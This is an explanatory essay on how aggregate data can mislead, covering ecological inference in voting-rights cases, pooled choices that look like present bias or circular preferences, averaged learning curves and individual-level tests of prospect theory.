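4. Correct the average with a second set of weights, one for each region, that would recover G's rate from the raw totals if they were exactly right. The correction applies these weights to the regression's errors.

Because of the last step, the result is right on average as long as either the regression or the weights are correct. Statisticians call such an estimator *semiparametric* because it assumes a fixed form for only part of the problem (here, the straight line in the groups' shares). It doesn't need King's bell-shaped distribution.

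McCartan and Kuriwaki tested the new estimator on 1,000 simulated datasets that followed King's model, except that the regions' characteristics affected both the groups' shares and their rates. Without those characteristics, King's method had a typical error of 5.1 points, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 22% of the time. With them, the error fell to 1.6 points and the intervals contained the true rate 74% of the time. The new estimator had a typical error of 1.3 points, and its intervals contained the true rate 99% of the time. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from including the characteristics, which analysts can also do with older methods.

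Adding characteristics can make estimation harder, because G's share must still vary among the places that remain comparable. In the Wallace example, analysts could limit the comparison to counties where a similar proportion of people were enslaved in 1860. Goodman's assumption would be more believable within such a set, but those counties also have similar Black population shares today, which leaves little variation to estimate from. Similarly, the gap between men's and women's voting is hard to estimate from election results because nearly every precinct is about half female.

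No analyst can list every relevant characteristic, so McCartan and Kuriwaki also provide a *sensitivity analysis*, which calculates how wrong an estimate could be if something important is missing. The error is at most

ρ × k × C₁ × C₂

Here k is a scale the analyst can estimate from the data, and ρ is a correlation that can't exceed 1. C₁ measures how much of the remaining variation in the totals the missing characteristic would explain. C₂ increases with how much of the remaining variation in G's share it would explain. The analyst can't observe C₁ or C₂, but can compute what they would be for each characteristic already in the model and ask whether a missing one is likely to be stronger. The *robustness value* is a single number for how strong a missing characteristic would have to be, on both measures, to produce an error of a chosen size.

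Kuriwaki and McCartan applied this analysis to the 1968 presidential election in eleven Southern states. Even after controlling for state, education, income and farming, they wrongly estimated that white people voted for Wallace at a rate about 10 percentage points lower than other people. Leaving out state alone could have shifted the estimate by nearly 100 points, a strong sign that a characteristic they hadn't controlled for might also reverse it. The analysis can't correct the estimate, but here it would have been a good reason not to publish it.

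### Tests against known answers

Some US states publish voter files that record each person's race and party registration. Researchers can total these records by precinct, run ecological inference on the totals alone, and compare the estimates with the individual records.

McCartan and Kuriwaki did this for 1,759 precincts in the Miami area, estimating the share of each racial group's party registrants who were Republicans. Hispanic voters there are a hard case because about 40% were registered Republicans in census tracts where most Hispanic voters were of Cuban origin, compared with 24% elsewhere. A regression that controlled for no characteristics overstated Republican registration by 9 points among both white and Hispanic voters, and gave negative percentages for Black and Asian voters. When they controlled for 16 characteristics and the local area, the error was 2 points for white voters,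 0.4 for Hispanic voters and 2.5 for Black voters. The estimate for Asian voters, a small group, also improved but remained unreliable. Estimates for single precincts were much less accurate, with a typical error of 7 points for white voters and 14 for Asian voters.

Kuriwaki and McCartan's North Carolina test, which covered 2,465 precincts and 5.1 million registered voters, was less encouraging. The table compares the percentage of each group registered as Democrats with the estimates that four methods produced from the precinct totals. The count model, published by Ori Rosen and colleagues in 2001, extends King's approach to elections with more than two options. Only the estimates in the last column use precinct characteristics.

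| | Truth | Goodman | King | Count model | McCartan and Kuriwaki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.5 | 17.5 | 13.8 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| Black | 73.8 | 84.8 | 85.8 | 83.3 | 84.2 |
| Hispanic | 33.2 | 8.1 | 85.9 | 12.3 | 28.7 |
| Gap between Black and white | 54.3 | 67.3 | 72.0 | 65.5 | 66.6 |

Every method overstated the gap between Black and white voters by 11 to 18 points. Including the characteristics (education, age, income, population density and distance from a city or university) greatly improved the estimates for Hispanic voters but hardly improved the estimate of this gap. The new estimator's gap was within a point of Goodman's. It also put Republican registration among Black voters at −4%, so it could still give impossible answers. The results may differ from Miami's because the characteristics in the Miami model included past election results.

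The worst estimates had misleadingly small standard errors. King's method estimated Democratic registration among Hispanic voters at 86%, with a standard error of about 1 point, when the true figure was 33%. No precinct in the state was more than 27% Hispanic, so the bounds did little to limit the estimate, which depended on extrapolating far beyond the data. The count model was also sensitive to a seemingly minor choice of categories. Its estimate of Democratic registration among Black voters dropped from 83% to 42% when the researchers treated Libertarians, 0.6% of registered voters, as a separate category instead of merging them with independents.

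A further test used ballot records from 63 congressional districts to see how many people voted for one party's presidential candidate and the other party's House candidate. About 5% of voters who chose a major-party presidential candidate split their votes this way. The methods tended to underestimate this share, often by 2 or 3 percentage points, which is a large error for something so uncommon.

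The errors in the two tests have the same cause. The most uniform precincts influence a fitted line most, and people there were not typical of their group. Black voters in heavily Black precincts were more often Democrats than Black voters elsewhere, and Biden's voters were least likely to split their ticket in precincts where nearly everybody voted for Biden. Both cases look like contextual reinforcement, and Elzayn and colleagues' formulas imply that Goodman's regression then overstates the gap between groups. An analyst with good reason to expect reinforcement can treat Goodman's gap as an upper limit rather than an estimate.

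Kuriwaki and McCartan remain confident that party registration in North Carolina differs greatly by race, because leaving any one characteristic out of their model shifted the gap by less than 10 points. That seems right. Group totals were good enough to show that the difference was large and which direction it ran, but not to measure it to within 10 points.

### Evidence in voting-rights cases

Courts in the US have relied on these methods for decades. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, as amended in 1982, forbids voting arrangements that give members of a racial group less opportunity than other people to elect representatives of their choice. A state can reduce that opportunity by spreading a minority's voters thinly over many districts, but only if the majority votes differently. Ballots are secret, so plaintiffs usually have to show this difference using precinct results and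 census figures.

In *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), a challenge to North Carolina's legislative districts, the Supreme Court set out what plaintiffs must prove. They must show that the minority group is large and compact enough to form a majority in a reasonably drawn district, that its members are politically cohesive, and that the white majority votes sufficiently as a bloc to defeat the minority's preferred candidate. If they do, the court then considers the wider circumstances. Ecological inference supplied much of the evidence on cohesion and bloc voting. The plaintiffs' expert used Goodman's regression and also compared precincts that were almost entirely Black or almost entirely white, where the bounds on the larger group's vote are narrow.

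Courts in the late 1980s asked whether voting was racially polarised, whatever the causes. Some scholars concluded that analysts should not control for anything, because controlling for income, for example, might remove part of the difference between racial groups. Kuriwaki and McCartan reply that their method doesn't remove it. The method uses income to estimate how Black residents vote in poorer and richer places, then averages those rates over the places where Black residents live. The result is still the rate for all Black voters, so it reflects any difference that comes from income.

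The U.S. Supreme Court has since changed the question in *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided six to three on 29 April 2026. The case concerned a congressional map with a second majority-Black district. Louisiana had drawn it after a federal judge found that its 2022 map, which had only one, probably violated Section 2. The majority held that Section 2 had not required the second district, so the state had no sufficient reason to use race in drawing it, and the new map was unconstitutional.

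Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion keeps the *Gingles* framework but changes what plaintiffs must show under each part. Their example maps can't use race as a criterion, and must meet the state's legitimate goals, including its political ones, just as well as the state's own map does. To prove cohesion and bloc voting, plaintiffs must provide an analysis that controls for party affiliation and shows racial bloc voting that party can't explain. The voters who had challenged the 2022 map offered evidence that Black and white residents consistently supported different candidates. The majority wrote that "simply pointing to inter-party racial polarization proves nothing", and rejected the evidence because it did not control for party.

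The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), a legal summary for Congress, describes the decision as significantly narrowing Section 2 claims. Justice Elena Kagan went much further in her dissent, writing that it leaves the section "all but a dead letter", according to the National Constitution Center's *The Supreme Court's Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering*.

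The decision changes what ecological inference needs to estimate. Suppose 90% of a district's Black voters and 20% of its white voters are Democrats, the rest are Republicans, and everyone votes for their own party's candidate. The gap between Black and white voters in support for the Democratic candidate is 70 points. But Black and white Democrats vote identically, as do Black and white Republicans, so the gap after controlling for party is zero. An analyst could estimate the 70-point gap perfectly and still not meet the new test.

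Using income to better estimate how Black residents vote, as Kuriwaki and McCartan do, is therefore different from controlling for party, as the Court now requires. The majority's example of suitable evidence comes from *Gingles*, where most white voters in Democratic primaries did not vote for any Black candidate. Analysts can still apply ecological inference to primary results, which let them compare voters who chose the same party's primary.

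General elections are harder to analyse. In a state whose voter files record race and party, an analyst can count groups such as Black Democrats and white Republicans in each precinct and estimate a rate for each group. These groups are smaller, and fewer precincts consist almost entirely of one group, so the bounds are wider and the fitted line must extend further beyond the data. In McCartan and Kuriwaki's simulations, adding characteristics of places barely affected the error, but adding groups increased it substantially. Where voters don't register by party, analysts would have to estimate party as well, often from the same election returns they are trying to explain.

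## Can consistent people look biased when their choices are pooled?

A person has a *behavioural bias* when their choices systematically depart from a standard of consistency, for example when their preference reverses as a date approaches. Much of the evidence for such biases comes from pooled data. Pooling does no harm if everybody is alike, but if people differ, the pooled figures can look exactly like a bias even when nobody in the group is biased.

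### Averaging different levels of patience

Most people would rather have 100 dollars now than 100 dollars in a year. Economists measure a person's patience with a *discount factor*, the number that multiplies the value of a sum for each year the person has to wait. Someone with a discount factor of 0.9 values 100 dollars in a year as much as 90 dollars now, and 100 dollars in two years as much as 81 dollars now. A person who applies the same factor to every year is *time-consistent*. If they prefer 140 dollars in a year to 100 dollars now, they also prefer 140 dollars in eleven years to 100 dollars in ten, and they won't change their mind as the dates get closer.

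Many experiments have instead found that people are very impatient about short delays and much more patient about long ones. Such a person might take 100 dollars now over 140 dollars in a year, yet choose the 140 dollars if both payments were ten years further away. Economists call this reversal *present bias*. They call the pattern of weights behind it *hyperbolic discounting*, because the weights follow a curve like 1 / (1 + kt), where t is the delay and k is a constant, instead of shrinking by the same percentage every year.

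Now suppose that two time-consistent people have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5.

| Delay | Patient person's weight | Impatient person's weight | Average weight | Fall in the average over the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 year | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 2 years | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 24% |
| 3 years | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 19% |
| 10 years | 0.349 | 0.001 | 0.175 | 10% |
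| 11 years | 0.314 | 0.0005 | 0.157 | 10% |

An analyst who treated the average weights as one person's would see somebody who grows more patient as the delay gets longer. This imaginary person would prefer 100 dollars now to 140 dollars in a year, which would be worth only 98 dollars today. If both payments were ten years later, the preference would reverse, because the 100 dollars would be worth 17.5 and the 140 dollars 22. Neither real person's preference ever reverses, because the patient one always waits for the 140 dollars and the impatient one always takes the 100.

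The averages follow this pattern because the impatient person's weights shrink so fast that they soon add almost nothing to the average. After ten years the average is almost exactly half the patient person's weight, so it falls at the patient person's rate.

With many people, the average can be an exact hyperbola. Suppose each person weights a delay of t years by e^(−rt), where r is that person's own constant discount rate. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean m (many people with low rates and a few with very high ones), the average weight is

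∫ (1/m) e^(−r/m) e^(−rt) dr = 1 / (1 + mt)

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upwards. The economists Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, reach the same curve by spreading discount factors evenly between 0 and 1, which gives 1 / (1 + t). A researcher who plotted these averages would find a perfect fit to hyperbolic discounting in a population where every individual discounts exponentially.

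Whether the false bias appears depends on what the researcher averages. If the two people choose between 100 dollars now and 140 dollars in a year, one takes each option. The same happens if the payments come in ten and eleven years, so the share choosing the earlier payment stays at 50%. For any mix of time-consistent people, the share stays the same when both dates move by the same amount, because no one's choice changes.

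The bias appears if the researcher asks each person how much money now would be as good as 100 dollars later and averages the answers. For two people with yearly discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the averages are 70, 53 and 43 dollars for delays of one, two and three years. The bias disappears if the researcher instead works out each person's yearly discount factor and averages those, which gives 0.7 at every delay. In a larger group, taking the median answer also removes it, because people who differ only in patience stay in the same order at every delay and the same person is always in the middle.

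### Groups that have to choose together

Jackson and Yariv prove that the two-person example is typical. If people get the same satisfaction from a given sum, anyone who ranks the options by a weighted sum of their satisfaction over time will show present bias, as long as at least two people with different discount factors have weights above zero. This applies to a planner who wants the greatest total benefit, and to economists who estimate the preferences of a "representative agent", an imaginary person who stands for a whole population, because their estimate is in effect an average of everybody's preferences.

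A group might avoid the problem by adopting its members' average discount factor, but it could then choose a plan that every member thinks is worse. Suppose one person cares only about this year (a factor of 0), another cares equally about every year (a factor of 1), and the group uses 0.5. It must choose between two plans for the next three years, one paying 10, 10 and 10 and the other paying 11, 4 and 16. Both people prefer the second plan, by 11 to 10 for the person who cares only about this year and by 31 to 30 for the other. But with a factor of 0.5 the first plan is worth 17.5 and the second 17, so the group would choose the first.

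Jackson and Yariv's most general theorem proves that this kind of failure is unavoidable. They consider any smooth rule that combines individual preferences into a single measure of how good each plan is for the group. If the rule is time-consistent and never overrides a unanimous preference, it must use one particular member's discount factor. When every member has a different discount factor, the rule therefore reflects only one person's preferences.

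They also ran an experiment in which 60 participants each acted as a planner for groups of three. In one choice, the planner could give two members, with discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, either 105 each immediately or 160 each one period later. (The third member got 80 either way.) The later payment was worth 32 to the impatient member and 144 to the patient one, so the early payment had the higher total value, 210 against 176. When both payments were delayed by another period, the later one had the higher total value, 136 against 116. More than a third of planners chose the early payment in the first case and the later one in the second.

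Over several such pairs, three-quarters of the 60 planners showed present bias and only one was time-consistent. The rest leaned the other way or showed no clear pattern. The planners mostly saw what each option was worth to each member, with no real waiting involved, so their own impatience can't explain the reversals. About a third of them chose as if they were maximising only the total, and the others also disliked unequal payoffs. The experiment is good evidence that people who try to be fair to a mixed group will produce reversals. It doesn't measure how much of the present bias in real pooled data comes from differences between people.

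Jackson and Yariv cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live, on average, about 50% longer than he can, which gives her more reason to save. A researcher who sees only the couple's joint savings account could find present bias in it even though each spouse is time-consistent.

The explanation matters for policy because people with present bias may welcome a savings account that locks their money away, which protects their plans from a later change of mind. The two people in the table will never change their minds, so a lock would not help the patient one and would hurt the impatient one. But the joint decisions of a couple or a committee can reverse over time, so Jackson and Yariv suggest that such groups may need some way of binding themselves.

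### Circular preferences

A person's preferences are *transitive* if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Somebody who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has circular preferences, so they can't be following a fixed ranking of the three. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a group's pooled choices can look circular even when every member's preferences are transitive.

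Suppose a company has three designs for a product. A third of its users rank them A, B, C, from best to worst. Another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of users then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the company switched designs whenever two-thirds of its users preferred another one, it would keep switching from C to B to A and back to C, even though each user's ranking is consistent.

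The same thing can happen with one person's choices over time. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), the psychologists Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober imagine a student who keeps offering his adviser a choice of two places to meet. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. When the student doubts her rationality, she explains that she always picks whichever place is closer to the room where she has just taught, and that she teaches in a different building on each of three days.

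So a majority circle doesn't prove that anybody is inconsistent. Pooled shares can prove it, but they have to pass a stricter test. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C. At least 80% must then hold both preferences, for the same reason that at least 20 of the 100 users in the first example had to both use the assistant for work and want short answers. If all of them have transitive preferences, at least 80% must also prefer A to C. In general,

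P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

where P(A over B) is the share who choose A over B. This is the *triangle inequality*, and any population of people with consistent rankings must satisfy it for every trio of options, in every order. Condorcet's example gives 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1, so it only just passes.

Regenwetter and colleagues contrast the student's adviser with another one, who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. No mixture of consistent rankings could produce these choices, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, which is above the maximum of 1. His choices still look more orderly than the first adviser's, because the majorities form a ranking of A, then B, then C. If the shares came from many people instead of one, at least 10% of those people would have circular preferences.

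Violating the inequality rules out a population of consistent people, but satisfying it doesn't show that people are consistent. Suppose half of a population prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half has the opposite preferences. Every pair of options then splits 50 to 50 and the sum is 0.5, well within the limit, though everyone's preferences are circular. For up to five options, shares that satisfy all the triangle inequalities could have come from a mixture of consistent rankings, but the shares don't show that they did. The test applies to anything that makes repeated choices, and *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* uses the same definition for language models as for people and animals.

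The best-known evidence of circular preferences in individuals comes from a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky. He used five gambles in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40 (in 2007 dollars). Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences in the chance of winning and choose the bigger prize, but to choose the safer gamble when the difference was large. Such a person would prefer each gamble to the next safer one, yet prefer the safest to the riskiest.

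Tversky kept the eight of his 18 volunteers whose early choices showed signs of being circular. They chose between each pair of gambles 20 times, and he counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. By this measure, the choices of five of the eight were significantly circular. But the adviser would fail this test too, because Tversky pooled each person's choices over time and checked whether the majority choices formed a circle.

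Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle inequalities to Tversky's data. Six of the eight people violated at least one inequality, but only one of the six did so by more than chance could easily explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 people they had not screened, using three sets of gambles. Of the 54 sets of choices, two violated the inequalities significantly, and both came from the same person. They also tested 107 sets of data pooled across people from earlier studies and found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce.

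They conclude that there is little evidence of circular preferences. That is a fair criticism of the earlier studies, but their own results can't show that people are consistent. They estimate that their test would detect about 77% of violations picked at random, but no test of this kind can detect circular preferences that cancel out when choices are pooled.

Later work on individuals has found more circularity. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's experiment and four replications, fitting models to each person separately. In one of their models, people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in chances, which can make their preferences circular. For 27 of the 90 people whose choices were available, there was strong support for a model that violates the triangle inequalities. Some of the 90 had been screened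 as in Tversky's experiment, but in the three studies without such screening the figure was still 20 out of 77. Regenwetter and colleagues' own experiment stood out, with only one such person among 18.

Their threshold for strong support is fairly lenient, because the data need only be more than three times as likely under the model as under one that allows any pattern of choices. But they also used one set of a person's choices to predict whether another set would show a majority circle. A model with such circles had strong support for 20 of the 29 people predicted to show one, and for only 5 of the 31 others. This suggests that the circles are a lasting feature of some people's choices rather than random error. It doesn't prove that those people are inconsistent, because varying but consistent rankings can also produce a majority circle, as the adviser example shows.

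Gambles designed to produce circular choices may not be typical. In *Heterogeneity and Parsimony in Intertemporal Choice*, Regenwetter, Cavagnaro and colleagues (2018) separately modelled the choices of 61 people between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, and found no systematic violations of transitivity.

### Users who seem to grow loyal

Companies that sell subscriptions often find that many new customers leave quickly and that the monthly rate of leaving then falls. This can happen even if nobody becomes more attached to the product as they use it. Suppose 2,000 people sign up, and half of them have a constant 10% chance of leaving each month while the other half have a constant 50% chance. On average, 30% of customers leave in the first month but only about 24% of those remaining leave in the second, because more of the people likely to leave have already gone.

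| Month | Loyal users at the start | Other users at the start | Users who leave | Overall dropout rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 30% |
| 2 | 900 | 500 | 340 | 24% |
| 3 | 810 | 250 | 206 | 19% |

The overall rate at which users leave can fall even when no individual's chance of leaving changes. The people most likely to leave go first, so loyal users make up a growing share of those who remain. The demographers James Vaupel and Anatoli Yashin described this effect in a 1985 paper about mortality and other kinds of exit.

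The shares of users who remain after one, two and three months are 70%, 53% and 43%, the same as the average weights of the two people in the discounting example, whose discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5. The impatient person's weight makes up less and less of the average, just as the less loyal users make up less and less of the customer base.

The overall rate can even fall while every user becomes more likely to leave. If the loyal users' monthly chance of leaving rose from 10% to 12% and then 14%, and the others' rose from 50% to 55% and then 60%, the overall rate would still fall from 30% to 27% and then 24%. The company might conclude that people grow to like its product, when in fact all its customers were losing patience with it.

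The mistake could also be expensive. The company might see that the dropout rate is only 19% by the third month and pay new users to stay until then, believing that users who last that long become loyal. But a user with a 50% chance of leaving who stays for the payment will still have a 50% chance of leaving when the payments stop. To find out whether individuals change, the company would need to observe the same people more than once, for example by following those who leave and come back.

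With two million sign-ups instead of 2,000, the company would measure the falling curve more precisely but still not know what caused it. *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences* (Chen, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober, 2021) makes this point about pooled data in general. A population whose members all follow one theory of decision making can behave collectively as if it followed a competing theory, or a version of the right theory with quite different implications. Because the distortion exists in the population itself, large samples, careful measurement and repeated studies can't detect or repair it. A second laboratory that repeats the experiment on a similar mix of people will get the same misleading result, which will look like confirmation. Researchers therefore have to ask whether any theory that rests on pooled choices also describes the individuals,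 including prospect theory, the best-known account of how people choose between risks.

### Present bias in individuals

These results don't rule out present bias in individuals, for which Jackson and Yariv describe the evidence as mixed. Many people appear time-consistent when they make very simple choices in a laboratory, but models with present bias explain a good deal of behaviour outside the laboratory, such as how people save and how often they exercise.

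*Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) provides more direct evidence. The researchers asked online participants how much money at an earlier date would be as good as a larger sum later, with delays of up to seven years. The average answers followed the usual hyperbolic pattern, which could have come from averaging people with different levels of patience. But the researchers also converted each answer into the yearly discount rate it implied. If everyone had been time-consistent, the average of these rates would have been the same at every delay. Instead it fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year, so individuals' own answers must have departed from constant discounting.

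Enke and colleagues argue that most of this departure comes from the difficulty of the task. To test this, they gave people problems with the same arithmetic but no waiting. Participants valued 50 dollars shrunk by 4% twelve times, rather than 50 dollars due in twelve months, and any payment was immediate. The correct answer is about 31 dollars, and any other answer could only lose the participant money. Everyone faced the same 4%, so differences in patience couldn't distort the averages.

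The hyperbolic pattern still appeared. People undervalued sums that had shrunk a few times and overvalued sums that had shrunk many times, as if their answers did not respond enough to the number of steps. The implied yearly rate fell by 4.8 points for each additional twelve steps, 86% as steeply as with real delays. Economists often measure present bias with a number, β, that multiplies the value a person places on everything that isn't immediate, so a β of 1 means no bias. Nobody had to wait for anything in the shrinking task, but the standard method gave a β of 0.85, which researchers would normally read as strong evidence of present bias.

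Other results point the same way:

- The 500 people who did both tasks tended to give similar answers in each, with a correlation of 0.34 between the two.
- In another experiment, 60% of people's answers changed when they met the same question again. Among decisions where people were certain of their answer and repeated it, the fall in the yearly rate was only about a tenth as steep as among the rest.
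- When the researchers wrote the sums or dates as algebraic expressions and limited the time to 25 seconds, people became less sure of their answers and the hyperbolic pattern grew stronger.

Because differences between people can distort a pooled estimate of β, Enke and colleagues also estimated it separately for each of 643 people. Those who were less sure and less consistent tended to have a lower β, and so appeared more present-biased. The people in these experiments do discount inconsistently, but mostly because they make mistakes in working out what a delayed sum is worth. A bank might therefore help them more by showing what a delayed payment is worth today than by locking their savings away.

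Difficulty doesn't seem to explain one smaller effect. When the researchers moved both payments four or six months later, keeping the gap between them the same, the implied yearly rate fell by 3 to 4 percentage points. The fall was no greater among people who were unsure of their answers, and in the shrinking task the rate moved in the opposite direction. A mix of time-consistent people couldn't produce this fall either, because each person's rate would be the same at both dates. The fall is therefore the study's best evidence for true present bias, though it is much smaller than the hyperbolic curve would suggest. It also appeared when participants chose between real food-delivery vouchers, so it wasn't confined to imaginary money.

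Jackson and Yariv's theorem offers one explanation of why a single person might show present bias. People may weigh several motives at once, some more patient than others, such as wanting to enjoy themselves tonight and wanting to be comfortable in old age. If a person discounts the future at a different constant rate for each motive and acts on a weighted sum of them, they will show present bias for the same reason that a couple or a committee would. This person does reverse their choices as a date approaches, so the bias is real, and a savings account that locks their money away might help them after all.

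## Does the average person in the data exist?

Pooled choices can show a bias that no individual has, and any average can mislead in the same way. A curve or theory can fit a group's averages almost perfectly without describing any of its members, and how well it fits does not show whether this has happened. Psychologists first discovered this while studying how animals and people learn.

### Learning curves

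A learning curve plots performance against practice. A group's average curve usually rises steeply and then flattens, and many have concluded from this that each learner improves a little with every attempt.

Suppose ten people practise a task over five sessions. Each scores 20% until they work out the trick, and 80% from then on. Four people work it out in the second session, three in the third, two in the fourth and one in the fifth.

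| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who know the trick | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Average score | 20% | 44% | 62% | 74% | 80% |

Nobody ever scored between 20% and 80%, but the average climbs by 24 points, then 18, 12 and 6, which looks like steady learning with diminishing returns. The average would have been the same if all ten people had gone from 20% to 44% to 62% and so on.

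According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, the psychologist William Estes pointed out in 1956 that an infinite variety of individual curves can produce the same average curve, so averaged data generally can't settle the shape of the individual ones. In 2004 Charles Gallistel and two colleagues re-examined the records of individual pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice in several standard experiments. They found that single animals typically went abruptly, often in one step, from untrained behaviour to the level of a well-trained animal.

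Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, suggest lining learners up by when each one reaches a set standard instead of by the first day of training. For the ten people above, this would recover the jump. But when scores are noisy, a gradual learner first passes the standard partly by luck, so lining learners up at that point creates a small jump even if they all improved gradually.

Some individual learning curves rise gradually rather than in a single step. The psychologist Justin Harris fitted curves to the responses of individual rats and found that they often started late but then improved fairly gradually. Moore and Kuchibhotla think one animal can show both sudden and gradual learning. They trained mice to lick for water after one tone and hold back after another, and on some trials they took the water away. Early in training, the mice told the tones apart better on the trials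 without water. They seem to have learned the rule quickly but taken much longer to act on it reliably when water was available.

The evidence on people is similar. In 1961 the psychologist Donald Hebb asked volunteers to repeat back strings of nine digits, one of which kept returning among new ones. Recall of that string slowly improved, and later researchers treated this as a model of gradual learning, in which each repetition raises accuracy by a few percentage points. Musfeld and Oberauer (2026), in *Revisiting Hebb*, analysed two such experiments with about 300 people each. One repeated an array of six coloured squares 30 times, and the other repeated a list of nine consonants 20 times. Average recall rose gradually, as usual.

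Musfeld and Oberauer then fitted a model that gives each person their own starting point and speed, and also estimates how many people never learn. Learners tended to start late and then improve faster than the average curve implies, while many people never improved at all. The two experiments differed mainly in how many people learned and how soon they began. Once learning was under way, its speed was about the same in both. (The curve that Musfeld and Oberauer draw to sum this up combines the average start with the average speed, so it may not match any single learner either.)

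Averaging can also change the shape of a curve. People get faster at a task with practice, and for decades psychologists described this with a *power law*, in which each attempt closes a shrinking fraction of the remaining room for improvement. In an exponential curve, that fraction stays the same. In 2000, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort fitted both curves to 40 sets of data. The exponential fitted better in every set that had not been averaged, and averaging improved the fit of the power law relative to the exponential.

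*Power laws of learning and forgetting* cites a simulation study in which averaging exponential curves produced power functions. This happens for the same reason as in the discounting example, where averaging many people's exponential curves gave a hyperbola, a kind of power function. Theorists who designed models of skill to reproduce the power law may therefore have been explaining a pattern that came from averaging across people. A later comparison, *Refining the Law of Practice*, found support in most types of task for an exponential curve that begins after a delay, which fits the late starts in the repetition experiments.

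### Prospect theory, one person at a time

According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains, and react less to each extra dollar as the sums grow. Under the theory, people also give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

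The 1979 paper is based on a series of choices between gambles. In one, people could take 2,400 for certain or a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, and 82% took the certain sum. In the next, 83% chose a 33% chance of 2,500 over a 34% chance of 2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both options. Anyone who weighs the value of each outcome by its probability, as *expected utility theory* requires, must therefore choose the gamble on 2,500 both times or neither time.

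How many people broke that rule depends on how each person's two choices combined. If the 18% who gambled in the first case and the 17% who didn't choose the 2,500 in the second were all different people, 65% broke it. If the two groups overlapped as much as possible, 99% did.

Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang did this calculation in *Are you an exception to your favorite decision theory* for twelve effects from the 1979 paper, taking its percentages as exact. They conclude that at most 77% of people can show all twelve, and that possibly nobody does. The 77% comes from an error in one row of their table, and the true ceiling is lower. Four of the effects share problems, so a person who shows all four must side with the majority on all five problems involved, or with the minority on all five. The smallest majority was 58%, so at most 58% of people can do the first. The smallest minority was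 8%, so at most 8% can do the second. Therefore, at most 66% of people can show even these four effects.

Kahneman and Tversky reported that most individuals showed some of the effects. This doesn't mean the average person exists, because each effect can hold for most people even if nobody shows all twelve.

The 1992 paper added the *fourfold pattern* of attitudes to risk. People avoid risk when they have a high chance of a gain or a low chance of a loss, and seek it when they have a low chance of a gain or a high chance of a loss. In the original data, between 78% and 88% of choices fit each of the four parts. If these were shares of people, between 33% and 78% of people would fit the whole pattern, and 48% would if the four parts were independent. Tversky and Kahneman's Subject 9 took only 16% of the gambles with a low chance of a gain and 80% of those with a low chance of a loss, the opposite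 of the pattern in both cases.

The 1992 paper also gives medians for the numbers that determine a person's choices under the theory. One of these numbers, λ, multiplies losses, and its median of 2.25 is the source of the popular claim that losses loom about twice as large as gains. Regenwetter and colleagues invented seven people who all obey the theory's equations and whose medians match the published ones exactly. Their values of λ are 0.001, 0.09, 0.68, 2.25, 4.11, 9.67 and 9.95, so only one person has the median λ. That person judges the probabilities of gains correctly and values the thousandth dollar as much as the first, both contrary to the usual account. Each of the other six also contradicts at least one of the theory's main features.

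The seven reproduce the median answers to only six of the eight questions in the original test of loss aversion. *Four internal inconsistencies in Tversky and Kahneman's (1992) Cumulative Prospect Theory paper*, by the same researchers, argues that at least half of the participants must have violated the theory on one of the other two. Participants had to name the prize, x, that would make an even chance of $20 or x as good as an even chance of $50 or $120. The theory's equations require x to be at least $150, but the median answer was $149. A one-dollar gap seems weak evidence for such a broad claim.

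### What the critics replied

Regenwetter and colleagues call decision research a "Linda problem", after an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. Many participants judged that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The psychologist David Kellen replied in *Behavioral decision research is not a Linda problem* that averages are good grounds for rejecting an accepted theory and for first proposing a new one.

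Aggregate data can be enough to reject a theory of individual choice. "Prospect Theory: An Analysis of Decision under Risk" reports two choices in which one option offered a chance of winning 2,500. If everyone followed expected utility theory, the same share of people would choose that option both times, but the shares were 18% and 83%. At least 65% of people must have departed from the theory, though the percentages don't identify them. They also don't show that any of these people fit prospect theory, which was proposed in its place.

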